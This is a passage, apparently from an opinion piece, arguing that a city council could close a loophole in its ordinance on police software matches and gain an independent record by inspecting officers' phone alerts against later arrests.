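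That leaves the council, which wrote the rule and can question the superintendent, cut the department's budget or change the ordinance. It could make the ordinance harder to avoid by extending it to any match that officers request, receive or act on, whoever runs the software. It also needs a record that does not depend on the department's reports. If the council had had the right to inspect the alerts on officers' phones and compare them with the arrests that followed, it would have discovered the arrangement long before a newspaper revealed it.
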